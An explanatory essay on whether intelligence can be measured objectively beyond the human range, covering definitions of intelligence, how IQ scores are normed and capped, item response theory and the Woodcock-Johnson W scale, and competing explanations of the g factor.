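# Whether intelligence can be measured objectively beyond the human range

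## What it would take to measure intelligence without a human yardstick

Intelligence testing began as a way to compare people with one another, and it mostly still is. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) traces the modern test to the French psychologist Alfred Binet, who in 1905 gave children thirty short tasks, such as counting coins and remembering digits, and compared each child's results with those of others the same age. An IQ score is likewise a person's rank relative to other people. Researchers now also want to compare apes with crows, and language models with people and with each other. A rank among people is an awkward measure for these subjects, especially for a machine that outscores everyone who has ever taken the test, because the rank doesn't show how far ahead the machine is.

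People who studied heat had a similar problem. They could tell a warm bath from a hot one by touch, but only within the range that skin can bear. Thermometers work far outside that range, but it took a long time to make them reliable there. In the Siberian winters of the 1730s and 1740s, Johann Gmelin watched his mercury thermometer fall to −120°F and believed the reading, but the mercury had frozen. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Hasok Chang's history of thermometry, follows later work on the problem up to 1837, when Claude Pouillet put the freezing point of mercury near −40°C using three methods that agreed: the expansion of air, the expansion of alcohol and the current in a thermocouple. Whether any test of intelligence can go past the human range in the same way is an open question, partly because people disagree about what such a test should measure.

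### Definitions that pull apart

In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), the psychologist Edwin Boring bluntly defined intelligence as what the tests test. He called the definition narrow and offered it as a starting point until further observation allowed psychologists to extend it. But he would not count a maze or a puzzle-box as an intelligence test for animals until correlations tied it to the ability in question.

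Legg and Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that would cover dogs, flies, robots and chat programs. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) says they summarized some seventy published definitions as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They also expressed this as a formula, an average of success over all computable environments. Chollet finds two ideas in the definition, skill and generality, and thinks skill by itself is the wrong thing to measure, because a developer can raise it to any level with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. People who play chess well must have learned it with an ability they could also use to learn other things, but a chess program may have no such ability, since the intelligence that went into it may have been its programmers'.

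Suppose two programs play chess equally well, but one needed a thousand practice games and the other a billion. Under Chollet's definition, the first is far more intelligent, if both started with the same built-in knowledge. Under Legg and Hutter's, they score the same, and both score low because each has mastered only one environment. Under Boring's, neither can be called intelligent until it takes an intelligence test.

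*On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) approaches such disputes with explication, a method from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him describing it as turning "a more or less inexact concept into an exact one". Carnap thought nobody could prove the new concept right or wrong, only judge it more or less satisfactory by four criteria. It should be close to the ordinary notion, exactly worded, fruitful (meaning that it turns up in many general laws) and simple, though simplicity matters only as a tie-breaker. The new concept can depart somewhat from the ordinary one. Zoologists, for example, took whales and seals out of the everyday concept "fish", and the narrower concept was more useful to science. But defining intelligence as speed over 100 metres would be unsatisfactory, however exact, because it is too far from the ordinary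 notion.

The criteria trade off against each other, which is largely why the definitions disagree. Boring's definition is exact and has been very fruitful in research on people, but as Chen points out, it leaves out cats, dogs, infants and anyone who cannot read the questions. Legg and Hutter's definition includes all of these, but it relies on the word "wide", which is the sort of word Chen considers inexact. Chollet's is close to what teachers mean by a quick pupil, but applying it requires measuring a subject's prior knowledge and experience, and it is far from obvious how to do that in the same way for a person and a program.

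The word "intelligence" may also cover more than one concept. Carnap concluded that people who argued about "probability" had two things in mind, degree of confirmation and long-run frequency, and that no broader concept covered both. "Intelligence" could likewise refer to two separate things, skill and the capacity to acquire it. If so, no test will settle which one is really intelligence, and anyone who reports a score has to say which of the two it measures.

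### Who writes, who marks, who supplies the unit

The phrase "human yardstick" covers three roles that people have in a test: writing the tasks, judging the answers and supplying the unit of measurement. A measure can do without people in one role but still depend on them in the others.

A machine's ability to factor large numbers can be tested without a human judge. A person chooses the numbers, but a few lines of code can check the answers by multiplying the factors together and confirming that each is prime. The unit of measurement is also independent of humans if the score is the number of digits in the largest number factored, but not if it is the number of hours a good mathematician would have needed. In the Turing test, by contrast, humans do all the judging, and Chollet complains that this leaves the whole problem of defining intelligence to unreliable judges.

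The unit of measurement is the easiest part of a human yardstick to overlook. In *On the universality of cognitive tests*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013) observe that most tests of humans, animals or machines base the difficulty of a task on the results of some population, not on a definition of the ability. They add that early thermometers were no better founded, since their makers did not know exactly what they were measuring. So a test with computer-generated questions and automatic marking can still have a human unit, if the difficulty of its questions is based on how well people answer them.

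Above the human range, the three jobs differ in difficulty. People can write tasks that they cannot do, and mathematicians regularly pose problems they cannot solve. Judging is harder, but possible wherever checking an answer is easier than finding it. Measuring in units of human success rates or working hours becomes impossible, because there is no success or completion time to record for a task that no human has completed.

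### Positions, amounts and the horse

A norm-referenced score gives a position within a reference population, which Popham calls the norm group in *Popham on the Types of Test*. A criterion-referenced score describes what a subject can do, regardless of who else takes the test. Dziuban and Vickery (1973), in *Criterion-Referenced Measurement*, define it as status relative to a standard set beforehand. "Types faster than 90% of the class" is norm-referenced, and "types sixty words a minute" is criterion-referenced. The psychologist Robert Glaser argued for criterion-referenced measurement in 1963. He had tested bomber-crew trainees by the usual norm-referenced methods during the war, according to ASCD's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement*. Those methods might bother someone because a ranking always puts some trainee last, even if every trainee can do the job.

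Legg and Hutter reject norm-referenced scores for machines because some machines could outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and because the population of machines changes with every advance in technology. But criterion-referenced scores also have a weakness. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, note that scales for different abilities have no common unit, so the number of two-digit numbers a person can remember can't be directly compared with a level of skill at monitoring one's own thinking. They suggest going further and putting different abilities on a common scale, as James Watt did for very different machines with horsepower.

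Horsepower is a useful precedent for measuring intelligence beyond the human range. The unit is based on the power of a horse, but the scale still applies to a 3,000-horsepower locomotive, which is more powerful than any horse. The origin of the unit hardly matters because power can be added, so two equal engines deliver twice the power of one. It is unclear whether anything about intelligence can be added in this way.

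The standard vocabulary for this comes from the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens, who sorted scales in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) by what one can do to the numbers without losing information. On an ordinal scale, only order is meaningful. The Mohs scale ranks minerals by hardness from 1 to 10, but any other rising series of numbers would work as well. On an interval scale, such as Celsius, differences are also meaningful, but the zero is a convention. "Twice as much" makes sense only on a ratio scale, such as length in metres, which has a true zero. Water at 60°C is not twice as hot as water at 30°C. In Fahrenheit these readings are 140 and 86, a ratio of about 1.6, and on the Kelvin scale, which starts from absolute zero, the ratio is 1.1.

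Stevens classed intelligence scales as ordinal ones that "try to approximate interval scales". *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces a later version of his table, which lists standard scores, such as IQ, among the interval scales with a question mark. Stevens also thought it unnecessary to define zero intelligence, because psychologists study attributes that everyone has in large amounts compared with the variation between people. That is reasonable for people, but not once the subjects include a flea, or a machine as far above people as people are above fleas, and those are the cases where one would want to talk about ratios.

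### What right and wrong answers can fix

Test results start out as right and wrong answers. The usual way to get from these to something like an interval scale is item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimates the ability of the subjects and the difficulty of the items together. The simplest is the logistic model:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A subject of ability 2 has a 73% chance of success on an item of difficulty 1, from 1/(1 + e^−1), where e is about 2.718. The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty and 95% when ability exceeds difficulty by 3.

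The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty. Adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty leaves every predicted chance of success the same, so no set of answers can determine where zero lies. The unit is also a convention. In the formula as it stands, one extra point of ability multiplies the odds of success by e. If we multiplied all abilities and difficulties by ten and divided their difference by ten inside the formula, it would fit the same answers equally well.

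The model is valuable because, if it holds, the distance between two subjects' abilities does not depend on which items they took or who else took them. For example, if one subject has ability 2 and another has ability 1, their odds of answering an item of difficulty 1 correctly are 2.72 to 1 and 1 to 1. On an item of difficulty 3, their odds are 0.37 to 1 and 0.14 to 1. The first subject's odds are 2.72 times the second's in both cases because the difficulty cancels out.

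Even the equality of intervals depends partly on a choice. If we replace each ability and difficulty with e raised to that power, the formula becomes ability / (ability + difficulty). The predictions stay the same, but abilities of 1, 2 and 3 become 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, which are no longer equally spaced. The physicist Ernst Mach made the same point about heat. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains, different liquids expand at different rates as they warm, and Mach held that there is no fact about which expands evenly until people choose one as the standard.

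An item that everyone passes or everyone fails does not help show who is better. Its difficulty cannot be determined either, because if nobody has solved it, a higher difficulty always fits the results slightly better than a lower one, without limit. Likewise, the best-fitting ability for a subject with a perfect score is infinite. On a test of 100 items, all of difficulty 0, a subject of ability 5 has a 51% chance of a perfect score and a subject of ability 8 has a 97% chance. One sitting will hardly separate them, although the gap between their abilities is as large as the gap between a subject who passes half the items and one who passes 95%. Testers call a test saturated when this happens. Human results therefore cannot calibrate the items that every human fails, which are the ones that matter most above the human range.

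All this assumes that an item has the same difficulty for every subject. Long multiplication is a counterexample, since it is hard for people and trivial for a calculator. Romero and colleagues are more hopeful. They cite experiments with addition and anagrams in which the success of AI systems fell along a logistic curve as the tasks grew harder on a suitable measure. This is some evidence that the assumption holds for simple tasks, but it does not show that tasks no human can do would have the same order of difficulty for all machines.

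One way to bridge the gap is through a series of overlapping comparisons. People and weak machines take the same easier items, weak and strong machines take the same harder ones, and each overlap extends the scale. Josiah Wedgwood, the potter, tried this with heat in 1782. He gauged the heat of his kilns by how much a piece of clay shrank in them, then tied his clay scale to Fahrenheit's through a piece of silver, whose expansion he could compare with mercury at low temperatures and with clay at high ones. By his conversion, gold melted at 5,237°F, while the modern figure is about 1,948°F. His comparisons overlapped, but he had no good grounds for assuming that clay shrinks evenly with heat. In Chang's judgement, his critics' instruments were individually about as unreliable as his own and prevailed mainly because they agreed with each other.

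Anyone who proposes a measure of intelligence, for schoolchildren, crows or language models, therefore has four questions to answer:

1. What is the quantity, and what is its unit?
2. Who or what sets the tasks?
3. Who or what checks the answers?
4. What happens to the score above the best human?

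## The IQ scale and what a score of 200 would mean

IQ stands for "intelligence quotient", and it was originally a quotient. Binet's test gave each child a mental age, the age at which the average child does equally well. In 1912 the German psychologist William Stern proposed dividing mental age by actual age, and testers multiplied the result by 100. An eight-year-old who performs like an average ten-year-old has a ratio IQ of 10 / 8 × 100, or 125.

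On this scale, a five-year-old who performs like an average ten-year-old scores 200. Such a score makes no sense for adults, because test performance stops rising with age. A forty-year-old would need a mental age of eighty, but the average eighty-year-old does no better on these tests than the average forty-year-old. From the 1940s, beginning with the tests of the American psychologist David Wechsler, the major test makers replaced the quotient with a score based on rank but kept the name IQ.

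### From right answers to a rank

Psychologists write the questions for a modern IQ test and the rules an examiner uses to mark the answers. The test maker gives the test to a norming sample, usually a few thousand people who match the population in traits such as sex, education and region. The test maker then ranks people of the same age by raw score, the number of points they earned, and converts each rank into a position on the bell-shaped normal curve.

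Suppose 84% of ten-year-olds earn fewer than 40 points. On a normal curve, about 84% of the area lies below the point one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) above the mean, so 40 points counts as one standard deviation above the mean. The IQ scale sets the mean at 100 and the standard deviation at 15:

IQ = 100 + 15 × (standard deviations above the mean)

If about 84% of ten-year-olds earn fewer than 40 points on a test, a child with 40 points has an IQ of 115. If 97.7% earn fewer than 46 points, a child with 46 has an IQ of 130. If that same 97.7% had earned fewer than 60 points, a child would have needed 60 for an IQ of 130. This conversion gives IQ scores their bell shape, so the shape is not evidence of how intelligence is distributed.

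Wechsler's tests first convert the raw score on each subtest to a scaled score with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, then convert the sum of these scaled scores to a composite score such as the Full Scale IQ. Adding the scaled scores is reasonable because people who do well on one subtest tend to do well on the others, a pattern known as the g factor.

The normal curve also determines how rare each score is:

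| IQ | One person in | Expected number among 8 billion people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 130 | 44 | 182 million |
| 145 | 741 | 10.8 million |
| 160 | 31,600 | 253,000 |
| 180 | 20.7 million | 390 |
| 195 | 8.3 billion | 1 |
| 200 | 76 billion | 0.1 |
| 210 | 8.9 trillion | 0.0009 |

An IQ of 200 means ranking first among 76 billion people. The top-ranked person among the 8 billion or so now alive would have an IQ of about 195, and no living person could rank high enough for a higher score. A machine that beat everyone would also rank first, so it would get about 195 whether it beat the best human by one question or by a million. An IQ reported for a language model therefore can't show how far the model surpasses the best human.

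An IQ of 200 is 6.67 standard deviations above the mean. If raw scores were equally spaced units of ability, that distance would make sense even if nobody were that far out. But the test maker stretches and squeezes raw scores to fit a normal curve, and can do so only where there are people to rank. Beyond that range, the distance is a guess about how the stretching would have continued.

The number is also partly a convention. Raymond Cattell gave his Culture Fair Intelligence Test of 1949 a standard deviation of 24 instead of Wechsler's 15. About one person in 65,000 would reach 200 on Cattell's scale, and the same person would score about 163 on Wechsler's. For the same reason, an IQ of 140 does not mean twice the intelligence of an IQ of 70. On Cattell's scale the same two people would score 164 and 52, a ratio of more than three to one.

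### How few people stand behind a high score

The publisher of the WISC-V, the current Wechsler test for children, normed it on a sample of 2,200 children. By the normal curve, about three of them should have a Full Scale IQ of 145 or more. The publisher would need 14 samples of that size to expect even one child at 160 or more. *Extended Norms* (Raiford, Courville and colleagues, 2019) reports that only 16 of the 2,200 reached 150 on any of the test's many composite scores.

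The samples are smaller than they look, because the test maker compares people only with others of about the same age. The norming sample for the WAIS-5, Wechsler's test for adults, had 2,020 people. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* (Winter, Trudel and Kaufman, 2024) reports 180 people in each age band up to 69 and 100 in each band above that. In a band of 180, about four people would score 130 or more.

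Test makers use the normal curve to fill in the rest of the scale. LaForte, Dailey and McGrew (2025), in *WJ V Technical Abstract*, describe how they did this for the newest edition of the Woodcock-Johnson tests, an American battery for ages 4 and up. They sorted the norming sample by age into overlapping blocks of 250 people. For each block, they found the median ability and the 90th percentile, and treated the upper half as half of a normal curve.

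Suppose the median ability in a block is 500 and the 90th percentile is 516. The 90th percentile of a normal curve is 1.28 standard deviations above the median, so one standard deviation is 16 / 1.28, or 12.5 points. Someone with an ability of 550 is then four standard deviations above the median and gets a score of 160, even if nobody in the block came near 550. LaForte and her co-authors smoothed the results across ages and checked them, but the checks they list for the spread of scores are at the 10th and 90th percentiles. Scores above the 90th percentile, which corresponds to 119, depend on the assumed shape of the curve.

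Test publishers usually cap the scores they report. The ordinary WISC-V norms stop at 19 for a subtest, three standard deviations above the mean, and the chart in a sample *WISC-V Score Report* ends at 160. But the National Association for Gifted Children asked for norms that would distinguish among the highest-scoring children, and the publisher produced an extended set that goes up to 28 for a subtest and 210 for a composite. A composite of 210 would belong to one child in 8.9 trillion, a number more than a thousand times the world's population.

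Raiford and her co-authors tried the extended norms on 108 highly gifted children. About 43% of them got a higher Full Scale IQ than before, so the new norms distinguished between some children who had scored the same under the old ones. But the average Full Scale IQ rose only from 134.9 to 136.3, and the highest from 156 to 162. The highest composite of any kind was 180, for verbal comprehension, so no child in the study scored in the top 30 points of the printed scale.

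In the conversion tables, a small difference in performance can separate these scores. In Block Design, children copy patterns with coloured blocks. For a child aged between ten years and ten years three months, 52 raw points give a scaled score of 20, and 57 give 25. If scaled scores follow the normal curve, one child in 2,300 reaches 20 and one in 3.5 million reaches 25. A sample of 2,200 children seems too small to show that scoring five points higher on one subtest is that rare. The maximum raw score, 58, gives a scaled score of 27.

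Measurement error also makes the rarity of a high score uncertain. In the sample score report, a child with an IQ of 97 has a 95% confidence interval of 91 to 103. If an IQ of 160 were just as precise, its interval would run from 154, a score reached by one person in 6,300, to 166, reached by one in 185,000.

### Norms that go out of date

Because an IQ depends on how other people perform, it can change when the person does not. Average raw scores have risen since the early twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect after James Flynn, who first documented it systematically in the 1980s. Two large meta-analyses cited in *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* put the rise at about three IQ points a decade. So people who take a test with old norms get scores that are too high.

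A new edition of an IQ test brings scores down again. In *Longitudinal IQ Trends in Children Diagnosed with Emotional Disturbance*, a study of special education records from nine American school districts, scores dropped substantially when children moved from an older Wechsler test to a newer one. Children who took the same edition repeatedly gained slightly, which suggests that the drop came from the change of test rather than from the schools.

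Test makers now collect new norms every 10 to 15 years. American guidelines for diagnosing intellectual disability recommend subtracting 0.3 points from a score for every year since the test's norms were collected. The correction matters most in capital cases, because the US Supreme Court barred the execution of people with an intellectual disability in 2002, and the diagnosis normally requires an IQ of around 70 or below. Winter and her co-authors estimate that the WAIS-IV, whose norms date from 2007 and 2008, gives IQs about 5 points too high.

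That correction may be out of date. Winter and her co-authors studied 186 people who took both the WAIS-IV and the WAIS-5, and 98 sixteen-year-olds who took the WISC-V and the WAIS-5. Both groups showed a Flynn effect of only 1.2 points a decade. At that rate, the WAIS-IV error would be about 2 points. The samples are small, and taking two similar tests within weeks introduces practice effects. But researchers have also found the trend slowing or reversing in several European countries.

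IQ scores alone can't show whether people have become more intelligent, because every new set of norms puts the average back at 100. If we take a gain of three points a decade at face value over a century, someone of average intelligence in the 1920s would score about 70 today. Few people believe that half the population of the 1920s had an intellectual disability. Scores on different parts of the tests also don't rise and fall together. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* reports that, among Austrian Air Force pilots and air traffic controllers from 1992 to 2016, verbal fluency rose by 0.32 IQ points a year while performance on verbal analogies fell by 0.30.

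### A score tied to tasks

Intelligence tests can also produce scores that are not ranks. The best example is the W scale, which Woodcock and Dahl introduced in 1971 and the Woodcock-Johnson tests are built on. It uses the Rasch model, the simple logistic model of item response theory, but with a different unit.

LaForte, McGrew and Schrank (2015), in *Woodcock-Johnson IV Tests of Early Cognitive and Academic Development*, list the chances of success. A child 10 W points above an item's difficulty has a 75% chance of passing it. At 20 points the chance is 90%, and at 30 points 96.4%. In odds, these are 3 to 1, 9 to 1 and 27 to 1, so every 10 points triple the odds:

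P(correct) = 1 / (1 + 3^(−(ability − difficulty) / 10))

A child with a W score of 480 will therefore pass an item of difficulty 470 three times out of four, and an item of difficulty 500 one time in ten. If the model holds, these odds don't depend on how other children perform, so W is a criterion-referenced score. W also shows growth, because it rises quickly through childhood even when a child stays exactly average and has an IQ of 100 every year.

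Equal steps in a rank-based score can be unequal steps in ability when measured on the W scale. In LaForte, McGrew and Schrank's figures for a test of reading letters and words, one standard deviation, which is always 15 points on an IQ-type score, is 25 W points at 42 months of age and 32 at 66 months. By the formula, a 42-month-old who is 15 points below the median has about one-sixteenth the odds of passing any given item that a median child of the same age has. At 66 months, the same 15 points reduce the odds to about one thirty-fourth.

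Testers can compare children and also say what the comparison means in practice. For instance, a "relative proficiency index" of 60/90 in sound blending means that a child would succeed about 60% of the time on tasks that typical children of the same age get right 90% of the time. That puts the child about 16 points behind them on the W scale.

The W scale still has no true zero, so one person's score can't be treated as a percentage of another's. An anonymous spreadsheet, *WJ-IV W_score functions*, makes this mistake. According to the same spreadsheet, 500 is defined as the score of an average American ten-year-old.

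The W scale depends less on comparison with other people than IQ does, because neither its unit nor the meaning of a score depends on rank. But people still write the items and estimate their difficulty from human answers. LaForte and colleagues calibrated the second versions of many WJ V tests on 1,430 people aged 3 to over 80. If only one person in a thousand could solve an item, one or two people in a sample of that size would solve it, which is too few to estimate its difficulty accurately.

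The scale ends at about the hardest item that some people get right, and the test cannot distinguish among subjects far above that level. Psychologists could write harder items, but those items would have no W values until someone or something solved them. If only machines solved them, the values would measure how hard the items are for machines.

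## The g factor: a pattern among people

Adding up the parts of an IQ test makes sense only because people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on the others. Psychologists have found this pattern in hundreds of studies and call it the positive manifold. The g factor summarises it in one number for each person. Many psychologists also think g is a real ability, or a real property of the brain, that causes the pattern. If so, g would be an obvious thing to look for in an animal or a machine.

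### Spearman's schoolchildren

The English psychologist Charles Spearman described the pattern in 1904. He measured how small a difference 123 people, most of them children, could detect between two musical tones, two shades of grey or two weights. For 24 children in a Berkshire village, he estimated intelligence from their teacher's ranking of the class and from the two oldest children's separate rankings of the others for common sense outside school. At a preparatory school for Harrow, he used examination results.

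A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores go together. It is 0 when there is no relation, 1 when the relation is perfect, and negative when one score tends to fall as the other rises. At the preparatory school, every correlation was positive:

| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
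| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

In the table, a subject that correlates strongly with one other subject also tends to correlate strongly with the rest. We would expect this if every subject depended on one common ability, some more than others. Each subject would then have a "loading", its correlation with the common ability, and the correlation between two subjects would be the product of their loadings. So multiplying the classics–maths correlation by the French–pitch correlation should give the same result as multiplying classics–pitch by French–maths, because both products contain the same four loadings. The results are 0.455 and 0.442.

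Errors of measurement make correlations look weaker, so Spearman estimated how strong his would be without them. In the village, a ranking of intelligence and a test of the senses correlated at 0.38 on average. But the rankings correlated with one another at only 0.55, and the sense tests with one another at only 0.25. He corrected for this by dividing 0.38 by the square root of 0.55 × 0.25, which gives about 1.02 (he printed 1.01). Two other calculations also gave results close to 1, and he concluded that what the rankings had in common was identical to what the sense tests had in common.

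He checked the formula with a rifle target. A man and a woman shot at a series of numbered bands, and their hits correlated at 0.52. The formula raised this to 1.00, the correct value, since both had aimed at the same bands. The formula seems sound, but 24 children is a very small sample for a claim that two things are identical.

Spearman concluded that dissimilar mental activities correlate because they all draw on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". The phrase in brackets makes his conclusion compatible with most of the explanations that psychologists have proposed since.

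### How factor analysis works

The family of methods called factor analysis grew out of this work. Suppose a large group of people takes four tests, and every pair of tests correlates at 0.5. We rescale the scores so that each test has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1, which makes the total variance 4. Then we look for the weighted sum of the four scores that captures as much of this variance as possible. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise we could increase the sum's variance without limit by using bigger weights.

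All four tests are alike here, so the best weights are equal, at ½ each. The variance of the sum has two parts:

- Each test contributes ¼ × 1, which makes 1 for the four tests.
- Each of the six pairs contributes 2 × ¼ × 0.5, which makes 1.5 for the six pairs.

The sum, 2.5, is the eigenvalue of the first component, which accounts for 62.5% of the total variance of 4. If the tests were uncorrelated, the first component would have an eigenvalue of 1 and account for 25%.

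A component differs slightly from a factor because it includes some of what is specific to each test in the sum, while a factor includes only what the tests share. In this example, each test has a loading of 0.71 on the factor, since 0.71 × 0.71 is 0.5, and the factor accounts for 50% of the variance. The difference shrinks as the number of tests grows. With 40 tests that all correlate at 0.5, the first component accounts for 51% of the variance.

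*Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) cites figures of 40% and 50% for the share of variance that g explains in real batteries of diverse tests. Tests of similar content, such as vocabulary and reading comprehension, correlate more strongly than g alone would predict, so modern models add narrower factors for verbal ability, spatial ability and so on. Kovacs and Conway also point out that a general factor must mathematically exist whenever all the correlations are positive. Extracting g from a new set of tests therefore shows nothing beyond the positive correlations themselves.

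Researchers have found that very different sets of tests give the same g. In *Just one g* (2004), Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues studied 436 adults, most of them twins who had grown up apart, who took 42 tests from three batteries. Psychologists had designed the batteries with different ideas of what to measure. The tests' g loadings ranged from 0.31 for tracing a path through a grid of dots to 0.85 for working out relationships in a family tree. But the g factors of the three batteries correlated with one another at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. *Still just 1 g* (2008) reports a replication with five batteries.

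The factor is also useful. Johnson and her co-authors describe g as highly predictive of a broad range of life outcomes, of which the best documented are in education and employment. Full-scale IQ scores on Wechsler's tests correlate with g scores at more than 0.95, so research on what IQ predicts largely applies to g as well.

### Why the scores go together

The simplest explanation is a single cause. Spearman later suggested a kind of mental energy that fuels every task. The American psychologist Arthur Jensen, one of g's leading defenders, thought g might reflect the speed of mental operations, which would affect every mental task, though he denied that g was itself a mental process.

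Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that test scores can correlate without a single common cause. Suppose a mind consists of 1,000 small elements. In any given person, each element has an even chance of working well or badly, independently of the others. A test draws on 500 elements at random, and the score is the number of these that work well. A second test draws on its own random 500, about 250 of which will also be in the first test's set. The two scores therefore share half their variation, and the expected correlation is 250/500, or 0.5.

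Four such tests have the same correlations as the four in the example above. Their first component therefore has an eigenvalue of 2.5 and accounts for 62.5% of the variance, although these imaginary people have no general ability, only 1,000 unconnected elements.

Thomson's model also reproduces the orderly table. If one test draws on 81% of the elements and another on 49%, the expected correlation is the square root of 0.81 × 0.49, or 0.63. A single ability with loadings of 0.9 and 0.7 would give the same number. Spearman's correction doesn't separate the two explanations either. Two sets of Thomson's tests correlate at 0.5 both within each set and between the sets, so the corrected correlation is 0.5 divided by the square root of 0.5 × 0.5, or 1. The correlations of 0.99 and 1.00 between batteries don't favour a single cause either. Thomson's model also predicts them, because a large battery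 samples nearly the whole pool of elements.

*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, by van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, summarises other objections to Thomson, raised by Jensen and the psychologist Hans Eysenck. Some very narrow tests have high loadings on g, although a narrow test should draw on few elements. Scores for repeating digits forwards and backwards correlate only modestly, although the two tasks seem to share most of their elements. Brain damage sometimes impairs one ability and spares the rest, whereas damage to a pool that every test samples at random should impair every ability a little.

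In 2006, van der Maas and his co-authors proposed a different explanation, mutualism, using lakes as an analogy. If ecologists measured the water quality, plants and animals of many lakes, they might find that lakes that scored well on one measure also scored well on the others. They wouldn't need a hidden "lake factor" to explain this, since the parts of a lake affect one another. Mental abilities may also affect one another as a child develops. For example, a better short-term memory helps a child learn better strategies, and those strategies make more efficient use of memory.

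In the mathematical model, each mental process grows towards a limit of its own, and the other processes help it to grow further. In the simplest version, where all the help is equally strong, growth stops when

level of a process = its own limit + M × (sum of the levels of all the other processes)

where M is the strength of the help. The psychologists simulated 1,000 people with 16 processes each, and drew the limits independently around an average of 3. With M at zero, the final levels were uncorrelated. With M at 0.05, the correlations came out close to 0.5 and a single general factor fitted the results well. The psychologists got almost the same picture by setting M back to zero and making the limits themselves correlate at 0.5, which was their simulation of a single cause.

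In the mutualism simulation, two people can have equally high scores for different reasons. One may have started with exceptional limits for memory and the other for language. A child's starting levels have no effect on the final ones in the model, which fits a 1949 longitudinal study where test results from the first three years of life had practically no correlation with results at 18. But an M of 0.05 is a stronger assumption than it looks. By the formula, a process with a limit of 3 ends up at 12 if the other fifteen do too, so three-quarters of each ability would have to come from the other processes.

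Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory builds on Thomson's theory but has more structure. They think that tests of every kind draw on a limited set of executive processes, which psychologists know mainly from research on working memory (holding information in mind while using it). Tests also draw on specialised processes, such as verbal or spatial ones. In their account, two tests correlate because they share executive processes. Tests with similar content correlate more strongly because they also share specialised processes (Burgoyne, 2022).

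The effects of brain damage are easier to explain with this theory. Some injuries impair spatial ability and spare verbal ability, and others do the reverse. Kovacs and Conway argue that this could not happen if a person used one general ability for both. Defenders of g can reply that the injury affects only a narrower ability. Kovacs and Conway accept this reply for some of their other evidence, such as sex differences in particular skills, but find it less convincing for brain damage. *Process Overlap Theory* also drew criticism. One reply, *Getting Spearman off the skyhook*, asks whether the processes that psychologists infer from test scores correspond to anything in the brain, a question that is equally hard to answer for a single general ability.

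As a statistic, g is about as well established as anything in psychology. The dispute is about whether it is also a cause. A statistic can summarise things and predict well without causing what it summarises. A consumer price index goes up when the prices of bread and rent go up, and it may predict wage demands very well, but it doesn't make bread more expensive. Kovacs and Conway (2019) interpret IQ as this kind of index, summarising specific abilities. Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom (2014) conclude in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* that, if mutualism is correct, it is useless to search for g in the brain or the genes.

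Kovacs and Conway cite a mathematical proof that no statistical analysis of test scores can distinguish Thomson's kind of model from one with a single general factor.

### One mind has no g

Even if g has a single cause, what it can measure is limited because it comes from differences between people. Jensen pointed out that a psychologist could discover a mental process by observing one person, but could discover a factor only by observing several. Kovacs and Conway imagine the last survivor of a meteor strike, who would still have mental abilities but no g.

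An ability that everyone has to the same degree does not contribute to g. Suppose that each person in Thomson's model gained another 1,000 elements, all working perfectly. Everyone's test scores would rise by about the same amount, so the correlations and the g factor would not change. Most of the abilities that separate a human mind from a flea's may be shared in this way. Nearly every adult can follow a conversation and plan a meal, so these abilities contribute little to g.

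g's share also depends on who takes the tests. In the example with four tests, half of each test's variance came from g. If we select a group in which the standard deviation of g is half as large, the correlations fall from 0.5 to 0.2, and the first component's share falls from 62.5% to 40%. In a group where it is twice as large, the correlations are 0.8 and the share is 85%. The tests are the same in all three groups and only the spread of g differs, so a higher percentage doesn't mean that a group's members have more general minds.

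Differences in g also don't show how far apart people are in absolute terms. In Thomson's model, the average person has 500 elements that work well, and the standard deviation is about 16. Someone with an IQ of 130 would have 532 of them, only about 14% more than the 468 of someone with an IQ of 70, even though the two are very far apart in rank. Real minds may be nothing like this model, but the correlations between tests would be the same either way.

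Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, compares g with physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and climb better than average, so a battery of athletic tests would produce a general factor of fitness. That factor could help a coach pick a team, but it would not show that the human body can cope with any environment. The battery would leave out flying and breathing under water, because every human would score zero. Nor would the factor apply across species, since cheetahs run better than tuna but swim worse.

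The choice of tests also matters, although less than critics sometimes suggest. Johnson and her co-authors describe a 1987 study that inserted the same 17 tests into six batteries of eight tests each. The tests' g loadings in one battery correlated with those in another at 0.52 to 0.94, with a median of 0.83. Larger batteries agree better, as the results from the three batteries show. But psychologists wrote all of these tests for people and compared the batteries on a single group of people. The agreement is good evidence that g is stable across tests within that range, but not evidence about what happens when the subjects change. A general factor in mice or in language models, if researchers find one, therefore need not be the same thing as human g.

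A g score is therefore norm-referenced, like an IQ, and is no better at showing how far a subject surpasses the best human.

### What would show that g is in the brain

A defender of g can accept all this and still argue that the factor tracks something physical. Height also varies between people, and a statistician could infer it by factor analysis from the correlations between measurements such as sleeve length and trouser length. But a person has a height even with no one else to compare them to. Perhaps g likewise reflects a property that each brain has by itself.

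To show this, researchers would need a property that they could measure in one person without reference to anyone else, and that explained most of the differences in g. The candidates so far fall well short. One that Kovacs and Conway call promising is the integrity of the white matter that connects the brain's regions, but it explains only about 10% of the variance in g. A brain property could also correlate with g because it helps with a few common processes, which would fit process overlap theory.

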